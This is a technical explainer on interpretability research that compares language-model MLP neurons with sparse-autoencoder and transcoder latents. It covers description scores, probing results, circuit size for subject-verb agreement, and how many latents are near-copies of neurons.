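This fits the toy models in which a neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's wider activations often fall into several groups, each of which makes sense on its own. The weak activations may therefore have different explanations from the strong ones.

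Latents have a milder version of the problem. Bricken and colleagues found that the explanations fitted latents' weaker activations less well than their stronger ones. They suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to that of the feature it is supposed to capture, so that it also responds slightly to something else.

The effect of activation strength probably explains part of the disagreement between the earlier comparisons. Thresholding keeps only the strongest neuron activations on each token. Ye and colleagues kept ten per token, while Paulo and colleagues kept at least 32 and tested every part of the remaining range of strengths equally. But the studies also used different models, different scoring models and different mixtures of active and inactive texts, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

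### Common and rare concepts

A dictionary can have many more units than a layer has neurons, so it should have room for more specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this advantage with sparse probing on 113 tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, and the language of a text. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

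Researchers compared the latents of nine dictionaries with the neurons of the same models, using one unit per probe, and were surprised that neurons performed better. The average AUC was 0.84–0.88 for neurons and 0.79–0.85 for latents, depending on the model. Neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks and latents on 6 to 18, with the rest about equal. The gap narrowed but did not close with 16 units per probe.

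This does not necessarily mean that the neurons have clearer roles. Suppose a probe has to recognise texts about sport, and half of the sports texts are about football. A latent that activates only on football separates those texts perfectly from texts on other subjects but does no better than chance on the remaining sports texts, so its AUC is 0.75. A neuron that responds to many things, but slightly more to every kind of sport, could easily do better. Probing favours a unit that carries some information about all the examples over one with a precise but narrower meaning. The neurons in this comparison apparently also kept their weak activations, which helps them for the same reason.

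Latents did better on a few tasks that involved recognising a particular pair of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed this up with 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair they collected 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 deliberately difficult negative ones. Half of the negative examples contained the second word without the first (as in "national security"), and the other half contained the first without the second (as in "social media").

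The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the target pair for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. Neuron probes still had a mean AUC of 0.988 on this test, which seems to leave little room for a dictionary to improve detection. In the paper's results for individual layers of Gemma 3 4B, the AUC was 0.85–0.89 with one neuron, 0.98–0.99 with eight neurons, and 0.96–0.99 with one latent.

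The two results are compatible because a probe only has to separate the examples it is given. A neuron that responds to anything about government benefits would be more active on "social security" than on "national security" or "social media", and could score well. But calling it a "social security" neuron would be wrong, since its strongest activations might be on texts about pensions or unemployment. A high probing score shows that a unit contains information about a concept, but not that the concept is the unit's role.

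The number of units matters here. The Gemma layer has 10,240 neurons, which could hardly include one for every common phrase, while the dictionary has about 262,000 latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 small MLPs ("experts") with about 90,000 neurons in total, and only eight experts are active on each token. With these neurons, the strongest text contained the target pair in 20.1% of cases, far more than in the ordinary models they tested.

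Dictionaries of the same size also differed greatly, so size does not fully explain the results. For Qwen 3 4B, one dictionary with about 262,000 latents matched the target pair in only 2.6% of cases. Another of that size, which researchers trained to work even when using only some of its latents, matched it in 21.7%. Their AUCs were similar. Whether a dictionary has a latent for a phrase therefore depends a great deal on how researchers train it, and less on the model it is meant to explain.

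These comparisons suggest that neurons are nearly as easy to describe as latents if we keep only their strongest activations and ask about fairly common concepts. Latents are better if one description has to cover the whole range of a unit's activity, or if the concept is as specific as a single phrase. The strong activations may be enough to explain one prediction, but a researcher who wants to know everything a neuron contributes also has to consider the weak ones.

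### Why an untrained network can score well

In Ye and colleagues' Gemma results, neurons with random weights had a description score of 0.679. Trained neurons scored only 0.031 higher, and the SAE 0.103 higher. The differences were larger in Llama, at 0.095 and 0.161. So training makes units easier to describe, but neurons with random weights can still get most of the SAE's score.

A neuron can be easy to describe even in an untrained network, if the network is given real text. Each token has its own vector, and the neuron's random key has a larger dot product with some of those vectors than with others. The neuron might respond to "river", "Tuesday" and a closing bracket whenever they appear. A description that lists those tokens would be true and would predict the neuron's activity quite well. But the network can't use the neuron's response for anything, because the weights applied to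 it are random too. Researchers have also found describable latents in dictionaries trained on random networks.

The description score covers a unit's response but not its effect, which is the other half of its functional role. A high score shows that the response follows a pattern that a language model can put into words. That pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned, and even a learned response may have little effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, in trained models, descriptions of a unit's response often fail to predict its effect.

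Ye and colleagues kept all the activations of the untrained neurons, so the fair comparison for their 0.710 is 0.679. The thresholded neurons' 0.772 has no such comparison. If thresholding also makes untrained neurons easier to describe, some of the improvement comes from an easier test rather than a clearer view of what the neurons do.

Tests of a unit's effect are less open to this objection. Paulo and colleagues increase a unit's activation while the model writes up to eight tokens. The score is how much this text raises the probability that a second model assigns to the unit's description, compared with text the first model wrote normally. Very strong interventions can make any unit's effect easy to describe, for example by forcing the model to repeat one word, so Paulo and colleagues adjust the strength until every unit changes the model's predictions by about the same amount.

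On this test, SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B did much better than random directions, whose effects could not be described even in late layers. Some latents that scored poorly on fuzzing did well here. One had no simple pattern in the texts that activated it, but increasing it made the model write words related to reputation. Paulo and colleagues did not report this test for neurons. Of the comparisons above, only the one in which Claude judged the next tokens tested whether descriptions predict effects for both neurons and latents, and it used a one-layer model.

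## Does a circuit made of neurons need more parts?

Most of the description scores concern what units respond to. Circuit analysis also covers the effects units have, and it lets us count how many neurons or latents a circuit needs. If the same behaviour takes many more neurons than latents, the neuron basis is probably a poor way to divide up the computation.

Much of the evidence comes from subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should give "have" a higher score than "has". We can measure this with m, the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one.

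### Scoring a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, judge a circuit C by two scores. For the first, they run the model with every unit outside C held at its average activation over the example sentences. Write m(C) for the average preference in this run, m(M) for that of the full model, and m(∅) for the preference that remains when every unit is at its average. Then

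faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

For the second, they hold the circuit's own units at their averages and let all the others, written C̄, work normally:

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means that less of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

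Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the gap falls to 0.5 when every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 3.3 with the circuit alone and 0.85 with everything except the circuit, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.1. Completeness measures how much of the task the rest of the model can do without the circuit. If a model had two groups of neurons that could each do the whole task, a circuit containing only one group would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1 because the other group could still do the task.

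Holding units at their averages makes the task easier than it sounds. The sentences all follow a template, so the averages still contain whatever they have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. If singular and plural subjects are about equally frequent, averaging mainly removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The circuit therefore has to account for how the model tells singular from plural, but not for how it processes the rest of the sentence.

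### Ranking the units

To find the units that matter, we can compare a sentence x with a counterpart x′ that differs only in the subject's number, such as "The secretary near the cars". The most direct test is activation patching, which runs the model on x, replaces one unit's activation with its value on x′, and records how m changes. This takes one run per unit. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each counts as a separate unit at every token, so a five-token sentence would need over two million runs.

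Researchers therefore estimate the effect from slopes. The simplest estimate multiplies the difference in the unit's activation, Δv = v(x) − v(x′), by the slope of m at x. But the slope at one point can mislead. Suppose m = ReLU(v − 1), and v is 3 on the sentence and 0 on its counterpart. The true difference in m is 2, but the slope at v = 3 is 1, so the estimate is 3. Integrated gradients use the average slope between the two activations:

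IG(v) = Δv × (average slope of m between v(x′) and v(x))

In the example, the slope is 0 over the first third of the way and 1 over the rest, so the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. In practice, researchers average the slope at about ten points. Each point requires a backward pass, which computes slopes from the output back through the network, and the results can still be noisy in deep models.

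Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a method that needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. The model processes the sentence normally, but for the backward pass RelP treats some quantities as constants: the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor between 0 and 1 by which Swish multiplies its input. The score is then

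RelP(v) = Δv × (slope of m in the frozen model)

Freezing these quantities leaves one nonlinearity in a gated layer, the product of the gate and the linear input. The earlier neuron, with g = 4 and u = 3, has an activation of about 11.8. If we multiply each input by its slope, g and u get 11.8 of credit each, or 23.6 in total, which is twice the activation. RelP halves the slopes through the product, so each input gets 5.9 and the credit again adds up to the activation.

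The frozen model ignores some real effects, such as a neuron's influence on where a later attention head attends. However, RelP only ranks the units. Arora and colleagues then test the resulting circuit in the original model, with every nonlinearity working, so a poor ranking should produce a poor score.

RelP often ranks parts much better than a single slope does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods against activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model had to identify who was receiving an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the single slope. These scores were for a whole layer's output at each token, so they don't measure how well RelP ranks individual neurons. But on a benchmark where the parts were entire attention heads and MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that RelP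 and a single-slope method had the same average error.

### The early results against neurons

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had coordinates. They then ranked the units with integrated gradients and built circuits for four kinds of agreement sentence.

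Fewer than 100 latents explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Completeness showed a similar gap. The researchers had to remove just a few latents to eliminate the model's ability to do the task, compared with hundreds of neurons. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment with RelP, neuron circuits became somewhat more faithful, but it still took about 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance.

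Marks and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call any coordinate of the model's activations a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their baseline used the coordinates of activations at the same three places where they had trained the SAEs. Those places don't include an MLP's hidden activations, so these "neurons" were not neurons in the sense used here.

Ameisen and colleagues did test real neurons, and in a harder setting than explaining one behaviour. They replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model at once and had it continue ordinary text. Their largest cross-layer transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with an average of 88 active latents per token. As a baseline, they kept the model's own neurons but set every activation below a threshold to zero, trying a range of thresholds. Both cross-layer and ordinary transcoders did substantially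 better than the neurons at every trade-off between reconstruction, sparsity and ease of description.

They also compared attribution graphs, which trace the influence of each active unit on a single prediction. The graphs include error nodes, which have no explanation, for whatever the chosen units fail to reproduce. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. For the neuron graphs, they chose a threshold at which neurons were about as easy to describe as the latents of their smallest dictionaries. This prevents weak activations that nobody can interpret from making the neuron graphs more faithful.

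The baseline still had some disadvantages. Arora and colleagues point out that it selected neurons by how active they were, although a moderately active neuron can matter more to a prediction than a very active one. A single threshold may also suit some layers better than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3, the activation a neuron needs to be among the k strongest in its layer grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. If the same is true of the 18-layer model, one threshold for all layers would keep too many late neurons or too few early ones.

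### Looking inside the layer

Arora and colleagues returned to the agreement task with Llama 3.1 8B. They used the four kinds of sentence from the earlier study:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

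For each kind, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, took the k highest as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They did this separately for hidden activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. For the last three, they also tested latents from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, using the versions with eight times as many latents as the activations have coordinates.

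The 100-fold difference between hidden activations and MLP outputs appeared when units were ranked with integrated gradients. With that ranking, circuits made of hidden activations were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents. Ranking units with RelP instead closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

The MLP outputs did badly even though each layer has only 4,096 output coordinates to choose from, compared with 14,336 neurons. To see why, suppose a single neuron distinguishes singular from plural, and a later layer reads the MLP output along that neuron's value vector. If the vector is spread evenly over the output's coordinates, each coordinate carries 1/4,096 of the effect, so a circuit needs 2,048 of them to preserve half of it, whereas a circuit made of hidden activations preserves all of it with one neuron. Real value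 vectors are less even, but the example shows how circuits for the same computation can differ so much in size.

An SAE trained on the output doesn't have this problem, because it can learn a direction close to the neuron's value vector. Marks and colleagues therefore compared latents, whose directions are learned, with coordinates outside the privileged basis.

Arora and colleagues' attribution scores fit this explanation. The scores of hidden activations varied more than those of MLP outputs and had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for much of the total. High-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the model's layers, whereas high-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

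In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits made of hidden activations were also about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Neuron circuits were nearly as small as those made of SAE latents, and wider SAEs did not make circuits noticeably smaller. Hidden activations still gave smaller circuits than MLP outputs when the researchers ranked units by comparing each activation with zero instead of using counterpart sentences, and when they set removed units to zero instead of to their averages.

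All three models have gated MLPs, unlike Pythia. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse, so neuron circuits might be larger in older designs without gating. The agreement test compared neurons only with SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a transcoder would need fewer than 200 latents.

### Replacing whole layers with a few neurons

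A circuit for agreement can leave out every neuron that doesn't help with agreement, but a replacement for the MLP layers has to work on any text, so it is a better test of whether a few active neurons capture what the layers do. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran such a test with thresholded neurons on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

They measured success in two ways. Reconstruction error is the fraction of the variance in a layer's output that the replacement misses:

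error = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the true output, ŷ the replacement's and ȳ the average output, so always giving the average would score 1. The other measure, KL divergence, compares the two models' predictions of the next token. If p and q are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to each token,

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

This is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the original gives two verbs probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the replacement gives them 60% and 40%, the value is about 0.23.

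The measures can give different results because later layers may not use everything in a layer's output. Suppose the output differs from its average by 3 in a direction that affects the prediction and by 4 in a direction that doesn't. A replacement that reproduces only the first difference misses 16/25, or 64%, of the variance but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Without any adjustment, thresholded neurons did poorly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was above 1, probably because this model rescales the MLP's output to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream. If we remove most of the neurons, the remaining output may be small and point in the wrong direction, and rescaling enlarges the error. For example, if the true and thresholded outputs both have length 1 after rescaling but are 66 degrees apart, the squared error is about 1.2, while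 an output of zero would have an error of 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained some corrections while leaving the neurons' input weights as they were. The simplest is a matrix W for each layer, which transforms the summed output of the remaining neurons (they also add a constant vector). A larger version adds a shortcut, a second matrix that computes part of the output directly from the layer's input. The largest also learns separate adjustments for each neuron, depending on the sign of its activation. For Gemma 3 4B, the results compare with transcoders as follows:

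| Correction to the thresholded neurons | Reconstruction | Next-token predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | worse | worse |
| Matrix | worse | better |
| Matrix and shortcut | better | better |
| Matrix, shortcut and adjustments for each neuron | better | better |

The corrected neurons kept their advantage in prediction in the other models. The shortcut and the separate adjustments improved reconstruction but hardly changed the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn helps them reproduce a layer's output but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

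However, the comparison was not quite fair to the transcoders. The corrections were trained to reduce both reconstruction error and KL divergence, so their training directly rewarded good predictions. Researchers usually train transcoders only for reconstruction and sparsity. Training the same matrix on top of a transcoder, with the same two objectives, would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

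Neurons did less well in attribution graphs. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 units active per token (the range researchers find practical), Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than thresholded neurons, meaning that they explained more of the influence. TopK transcoders did not outscore the neurons. Keeping every neuron raises the score to 1, because the neurons reproduce the layer exactly, but the graph then has far too many parts to read.

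These graph scores and the KL results measure different things. To measure KL, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the model on the replacement alone, so the model couldn't use any information the replacement missed. An attribution graph keeps the missing part as error, and the scores measure how much of the influence on the output comes from that error. So neurons can give good predictions after a correction and still leave a large part of a graph unexplained.

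### Does a corrected neuron still count as a neuron?

The matrix W doesn't affect which neurons are active within a layer or how strongly they respond to a given input. It changes what they write:

W(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) = a₁(Wv₁) + a₂(Wv₂) + …

Each neuron still contributes separately, but its value vector is now Wvᵢ instead of vᵢ. The neuron responds to its inputs as before, but training may change its effect.

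This could be harmless if W only corrects the size of the output, but W could also make the remaining neurons reproduce the effects of those that thresholding removed. Suppose two neurons always fire together, with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we keep only the first because it is more active. Training can produce a W that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The replacement then predicts well, but we would attribute the second neuron's effect to the first.

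W can't do this freely for every neuron, because all the neurons in a layer share it, and in Gemma 3 4B each layer has 10,240 neurons that write to only 2,560 coordinates. W has about 6.6 million adjustable numbers in each layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 latents. The largest correction is harder to defend as a neuron basis because it learns something new for each neuron, which makes it resemble a learned dictionary with neurons as its encoders.

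A replacement with just the matrix still uses the neuron basis to determine which units are active, but their effects are partly learned. Its good predictions suggest that the strongest neurons carry most of the information the model needs, but don't prove that those neurons' original value vectors are enough to convey it. To learn what one of these neurons does, we should intervene on it in the original model. Arora and colleagues' circuits avoid this problem because their neurons keep their original weights, and the missing neurons are replaced only with fixed activations.

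### How much does the number of parts tell us?

The number of parts in an SAE circuit can understate how much the circuit contains. In Marks and colleagues' circuits, and in Arora and colleagues' SAE circuits, an SAE's reconstruction error can count as one part, just as a latent does. In Llama 3.1 8B, such an error is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't comparable to neurons, so they also tested their circuits without them. Performance dropped severely when they removed the residual stream's errors, and less when they removed only those of the attention and MLP layers. A neuron circuit has no such errors, because the neurons add up to the layer's exact output.

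Circuits made of neurons also leave out part of the computation. Arora and colleagues' circuits contain only MLP neurons, but the attention layers still move information between tokens. The 200 neurons therefore don't explain how the information that "secretaries" is plural reaches the end of the sentence.

We also don't know whether such small circuits exist for less tidy behaviour. Even when Arora and colleagues ranked units without counterparts, they used the same templates, and the averages still supplied what the sentences had in common. They have also traced circuits for other tasks, such as naming state capitals, but their comparison of circuit sizes between neurons and SAEs is based on subject-verb agreement.

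A circuit of even 200 neurons is hard to understand, because we also need to know how the neurons affect one another. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed the weakest connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

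Latent circuits can also be too large to label by hand. To get one small enough, Marks and colleagues raised the cutoff until 86 units remained, which reduced the circuit's faithfulness to only 0.21. Even after pruning, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs often contain hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections.

Circuits that work layer by layer may in fact need more parts, because a model often has to strengthen the same information repeatedly. The residual stream grows across layers, so what earlier layers wrote becomes relatively weaker. Each repetition adds another neuron or transcoder latent to the circuit. Using ordinary transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read,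 but it may also hide steps that the model takes.

The parts of a small circuit can also be unclear. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Some neurons had roles that fit the task, such as one in layer 17 whose positive activations mark plural nouns in several languages. The role of the highest-scoring neuron just before the verb was less obvious. Its activation has one sign for the English word "it" and the opposite sign for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Because "it" takes a singular verb, we can see why the neuron might help with agreement, but few people would have guessed this from the Russian words.

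The fourth-highest neuron at the subject noun is even more puzzling. Its automatic description mentions chemical production for one sign of its activation and French words such as "pourrait" and "va" for the other. The description may be poor, or the neuron may be polysemantic and contribute to agreement through activations too weak to appear among its top examples. We know from its place in the circuit that it matters to the choice of verb, but we would need further tests to learn what it represents.

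## How many latents are neurons under another name?

When Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders, they expected latents to look very different from neurons, because they took interpretable features to be combinations of "extremely many neurons". Shabalin and Piotrowski found far more overlap when they built attribution graphs for the same model from transcoder latents and from thresholded neurons. For many latents, a neuron in the same layer had similar top texts, similar effects on the next token and similar connections.

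If a latent is nearly a copy of a neuron, switching to the learned basis changes little for that part of the network. So we need to know how many latents are near-copies, and whether the rest show us anything about the network that single neurons don't.

### Matching a latent to a neuron

A latent has one encoder vector, but a gated neuron has two vectors on its input side, so we first have to reduce them to one. When g is well above zero, the neuron's activation, Swish(g) × u, is roughly g × u. If we change the layer's input slightly, the activation then rises fastest in the direction

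u × (gate vector) + g × (linear input vector)

With g = 4 and u = 3, that is three parts gate vector to four parts linear input vector. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, this direction is only 8 degrees away from their plain sum. With g = 4 and u = −3, it is equally close to the linear input vector minus the gate vector. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. (They call the linear input vector "up".)

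| Sign of the activation | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | up + gate | value vector |
| Negative | up − gate | value vector, reversed |

In a test on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average input direction at high activations was roughly as predicted. The shortcut works only because g and u happen to be similar in size in trained models. A gated neuron's scale is arbitrary, so an equivalent network could have a u ten times as long, and "up + gate" would then point almost entirely along "up".

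Shabalin and Piotrowski compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They call a latent a "neuron feature" (here, a neuron-aligned latent) if its encoder is highly similar to a neuron's input direction and its decoder to the same neuron's output direction, usually with both similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction would typically have a similarity below 0.1 to even its closest neuron. In most of the transcoders they examined, the neuron-aligned latents formed a distinct cluster, although its edge lay anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

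A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so a neuron-aligned latent need not be an exact copy of the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore took latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron's value vector, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the latent was active. The prediction was nearly perfect when the encoder similarity was above 0.7, with a median AUC of about 0.98 or more, but the median was only about 0.66 when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7. A close match on the output side is therefore not enough, and 0.7 is a safer threshold than 0.6.

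Even well-matched latents are active less often than their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron-aligned latent was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest neurons. It behaves like a version of the neuron that responds in only some of the same contexts.

### How common are the matches?

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron-aligned latents in 13 public transcoders. One count used a threshold of 0.6 in a single layer, two thirds of the way through each model. The other used 0.7 and averaged over the later half of the layers. These are some of the results:

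| Model | Share of latents (one layer, 0.6) | Share of activity (one layer, 0.6) | Share of latents (later half, 0.7) | Share of activity (later half, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 3.8% | 14% |
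| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 31.1% | 34% |

Neuron-aligned latents are a small part of most dictionaries but account for much of the activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. By the stricter count, they made up more than half of the activity in the later layers of 7 of the 13 transcoders.

Neuron-aligned latents are generally rarer in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activity rises from near zero at the start to over half by the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. Qwen 3 1.7B is an exception, as these latents had a larger share of activity in the earlier half of its layers (26%) than in the later half.

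In the Gemma 3 family, the share of latents that are neuron-aligned rises with model size. This may reflect the growing number of neurons rather than necessarily meaning that neurons in larger models have clearer roles. The number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504, while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 latents. If every neuron had one latent for each sign, these latents would make up about 5% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 16% in the largest, both close to the stricter count. The stricter figures for activity show no steady rise.

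Neuron-aligned latents are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs for nine of the transcoders, they made up 38–77% of the latents in the last third of the layers, compared with 10–33% in the first third. Removing the less influential latents changed the late-layer share only moderately, so the neuron-aligned latents are not mostly minor ones.

Wider dictionaries match more neurons, up to a point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of several widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents, 78% of the neurons had at least one match at a threshold of 0.7. With 256,000 latents, 93% did, and increasing the width to a million did not raise the share further. But these matches are based only on output directions. In the 256,000-latent dictionary, about 14,200 latents matched a neuron on both input and output. Counting each neuron once per sign, the layer's 10,240 neurons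 make up 20,480 units, so at least 30% of these units had no latent that matched them on both.

### Why an earlier study found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with the 16,384 latents of a transcoder for the same layer. Only 3.2% of the latents were aligned with a neuron, and 66% were clearly unaligned. They also found that 5.7% of the neurons were aligned with a latent and 41% were unaligned.

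The two studies use very different thresholds. Ye and colleagues counted a pair as aligned above a similarity of 0.9 and as unaligned below 0.3. They chose these values by reading the top texts of sample pairs. Above 0.9, more than 60% of the pairs had matching texts or topics, and below 0.3 almost none did. About 31% of the latents fall between the two values, and some of those would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7.

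Ye and colleagues also searched only for latents that write in the same direction as a neuron's value vector, not the opposite direction. A latent that stands for a neuron's negative activations has a decoder similarity close to −1, so their search would miss it. In the Gemma 3 4B layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined most closely, matched neurons typically had two latents, one for each sign, so the search could have missed many latents that correspond to neurons.

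On the other hand, Ye and colleagues compared only output directions, which makes a match easier to get, though it is hard to say how much this matters. An earlier blog post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, describes a similar experiment on a two-layer model of children's stories. About 29% of the units in the learned layer had almost the same output direction as a neuron, but the input directions of these pairs had an average similarity of only 0.15. Yet the activations of one such unit had a correlation of 0.99 with those of its neuron. In that model, requiring a match on both input and output directions would have missed units that clearly imitated neurons. But in Shabalin and Piotrowski's data, when the input directions matched poorly, the activations usually did too.

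The biggest difference may be between shares of the dictionary's latents and shares of their activity. Ye and colleagues' 3.2% is a share of latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski's stricter figures for Gemma 3 4B are also shares of latents, and they are also low, at 2.6% in the earlier half of the layers and 7.2% in the later half. If Ye and colleagues' aligned latents were active ten times as often as the others, they would account for about a quarter of the activity.

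In both studies, most latents matched no single neuron. Some of these latents still have a recognisable meaning. When Ye and colleagues read the texts that most strongly activated the unaligned units, 28% of the latents responded to a concept, compared with 16% of the neurons. They suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' roles into simpler parts, or may have created units that correspond to nothing in the layer, but they could not tell which from their analysis.

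### Do the other latents reflect the network?

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without working the way the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. The training data repeatedly included one input with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a latent that responded to this input and wrote all three 1s at once, although the layer has no such unit. Training for sparsity encourages this because one active latent replaces three.

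We can detect the difference by changing the input slightly. Suppose the latent has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, the layer and the transcoder both give (1, 1, 1). If we raise x₁ to 1.1, the layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The table of all such slopes, showing how much each output changes with each input, is called the Jacobian. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compare a transcoder with a layer by treating their two Jacobians as long lists of numbers and taking the cosine similarity. In the example above it is about 0.58, even though the outputs are identical. A transcoder's Jacobian is also easy to divide among its latents:

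J = Σⱼ dⱼeⱼᵀ, summed over the active latents

Each term is a matrix that multiplies every entry of the decoder vector by every entry of the encoder vector.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used this to test the neuron-aligned latents and the others separately. In Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's slopes had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's. The neuron-aligned latents alone also reached about 0.3, but the rest reached only about 0.05. Late layers of the 12B and 27B models gave similar results. So most latents contribute almost nothing to the transcoder's match with the layer's slopes.

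Even 0.3 is a poor match, since the transcoder's slopes then account for at most 9% of the squared size of the layer's slopes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a Jacobian built from 50 latents can vary in at most 50 independent directions. The same limit applies to thresholded neurons, yet with equally many active units they scored 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

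Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether latents recur when training starts from different random weights. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had one with a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron-aligned | Both |
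|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the dictionary with 256,000 latents, 89% of the neuron-aligned latents recurred, compared with about 3% of the others. Making the dictionary four times as wide added only 1,600 recurring latents. But slightly more than half of the recurring latents in the widest dictionary were not neuron-aligned.

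JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not worked out what these latents are. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU, so we can't assume that their unaligned latents are as unstable as those in the TopK dictionaries.

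The remaining test measured how far training moved each latent's encoder from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoders of neuron-aligned latents ended up at right angles to their starting directions, as we would expect if training had completely replaced the random direction. The other latents' encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, and many were above 0.8, so part of what they respond to is left over from the random start. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most latents that were ever active had moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron.

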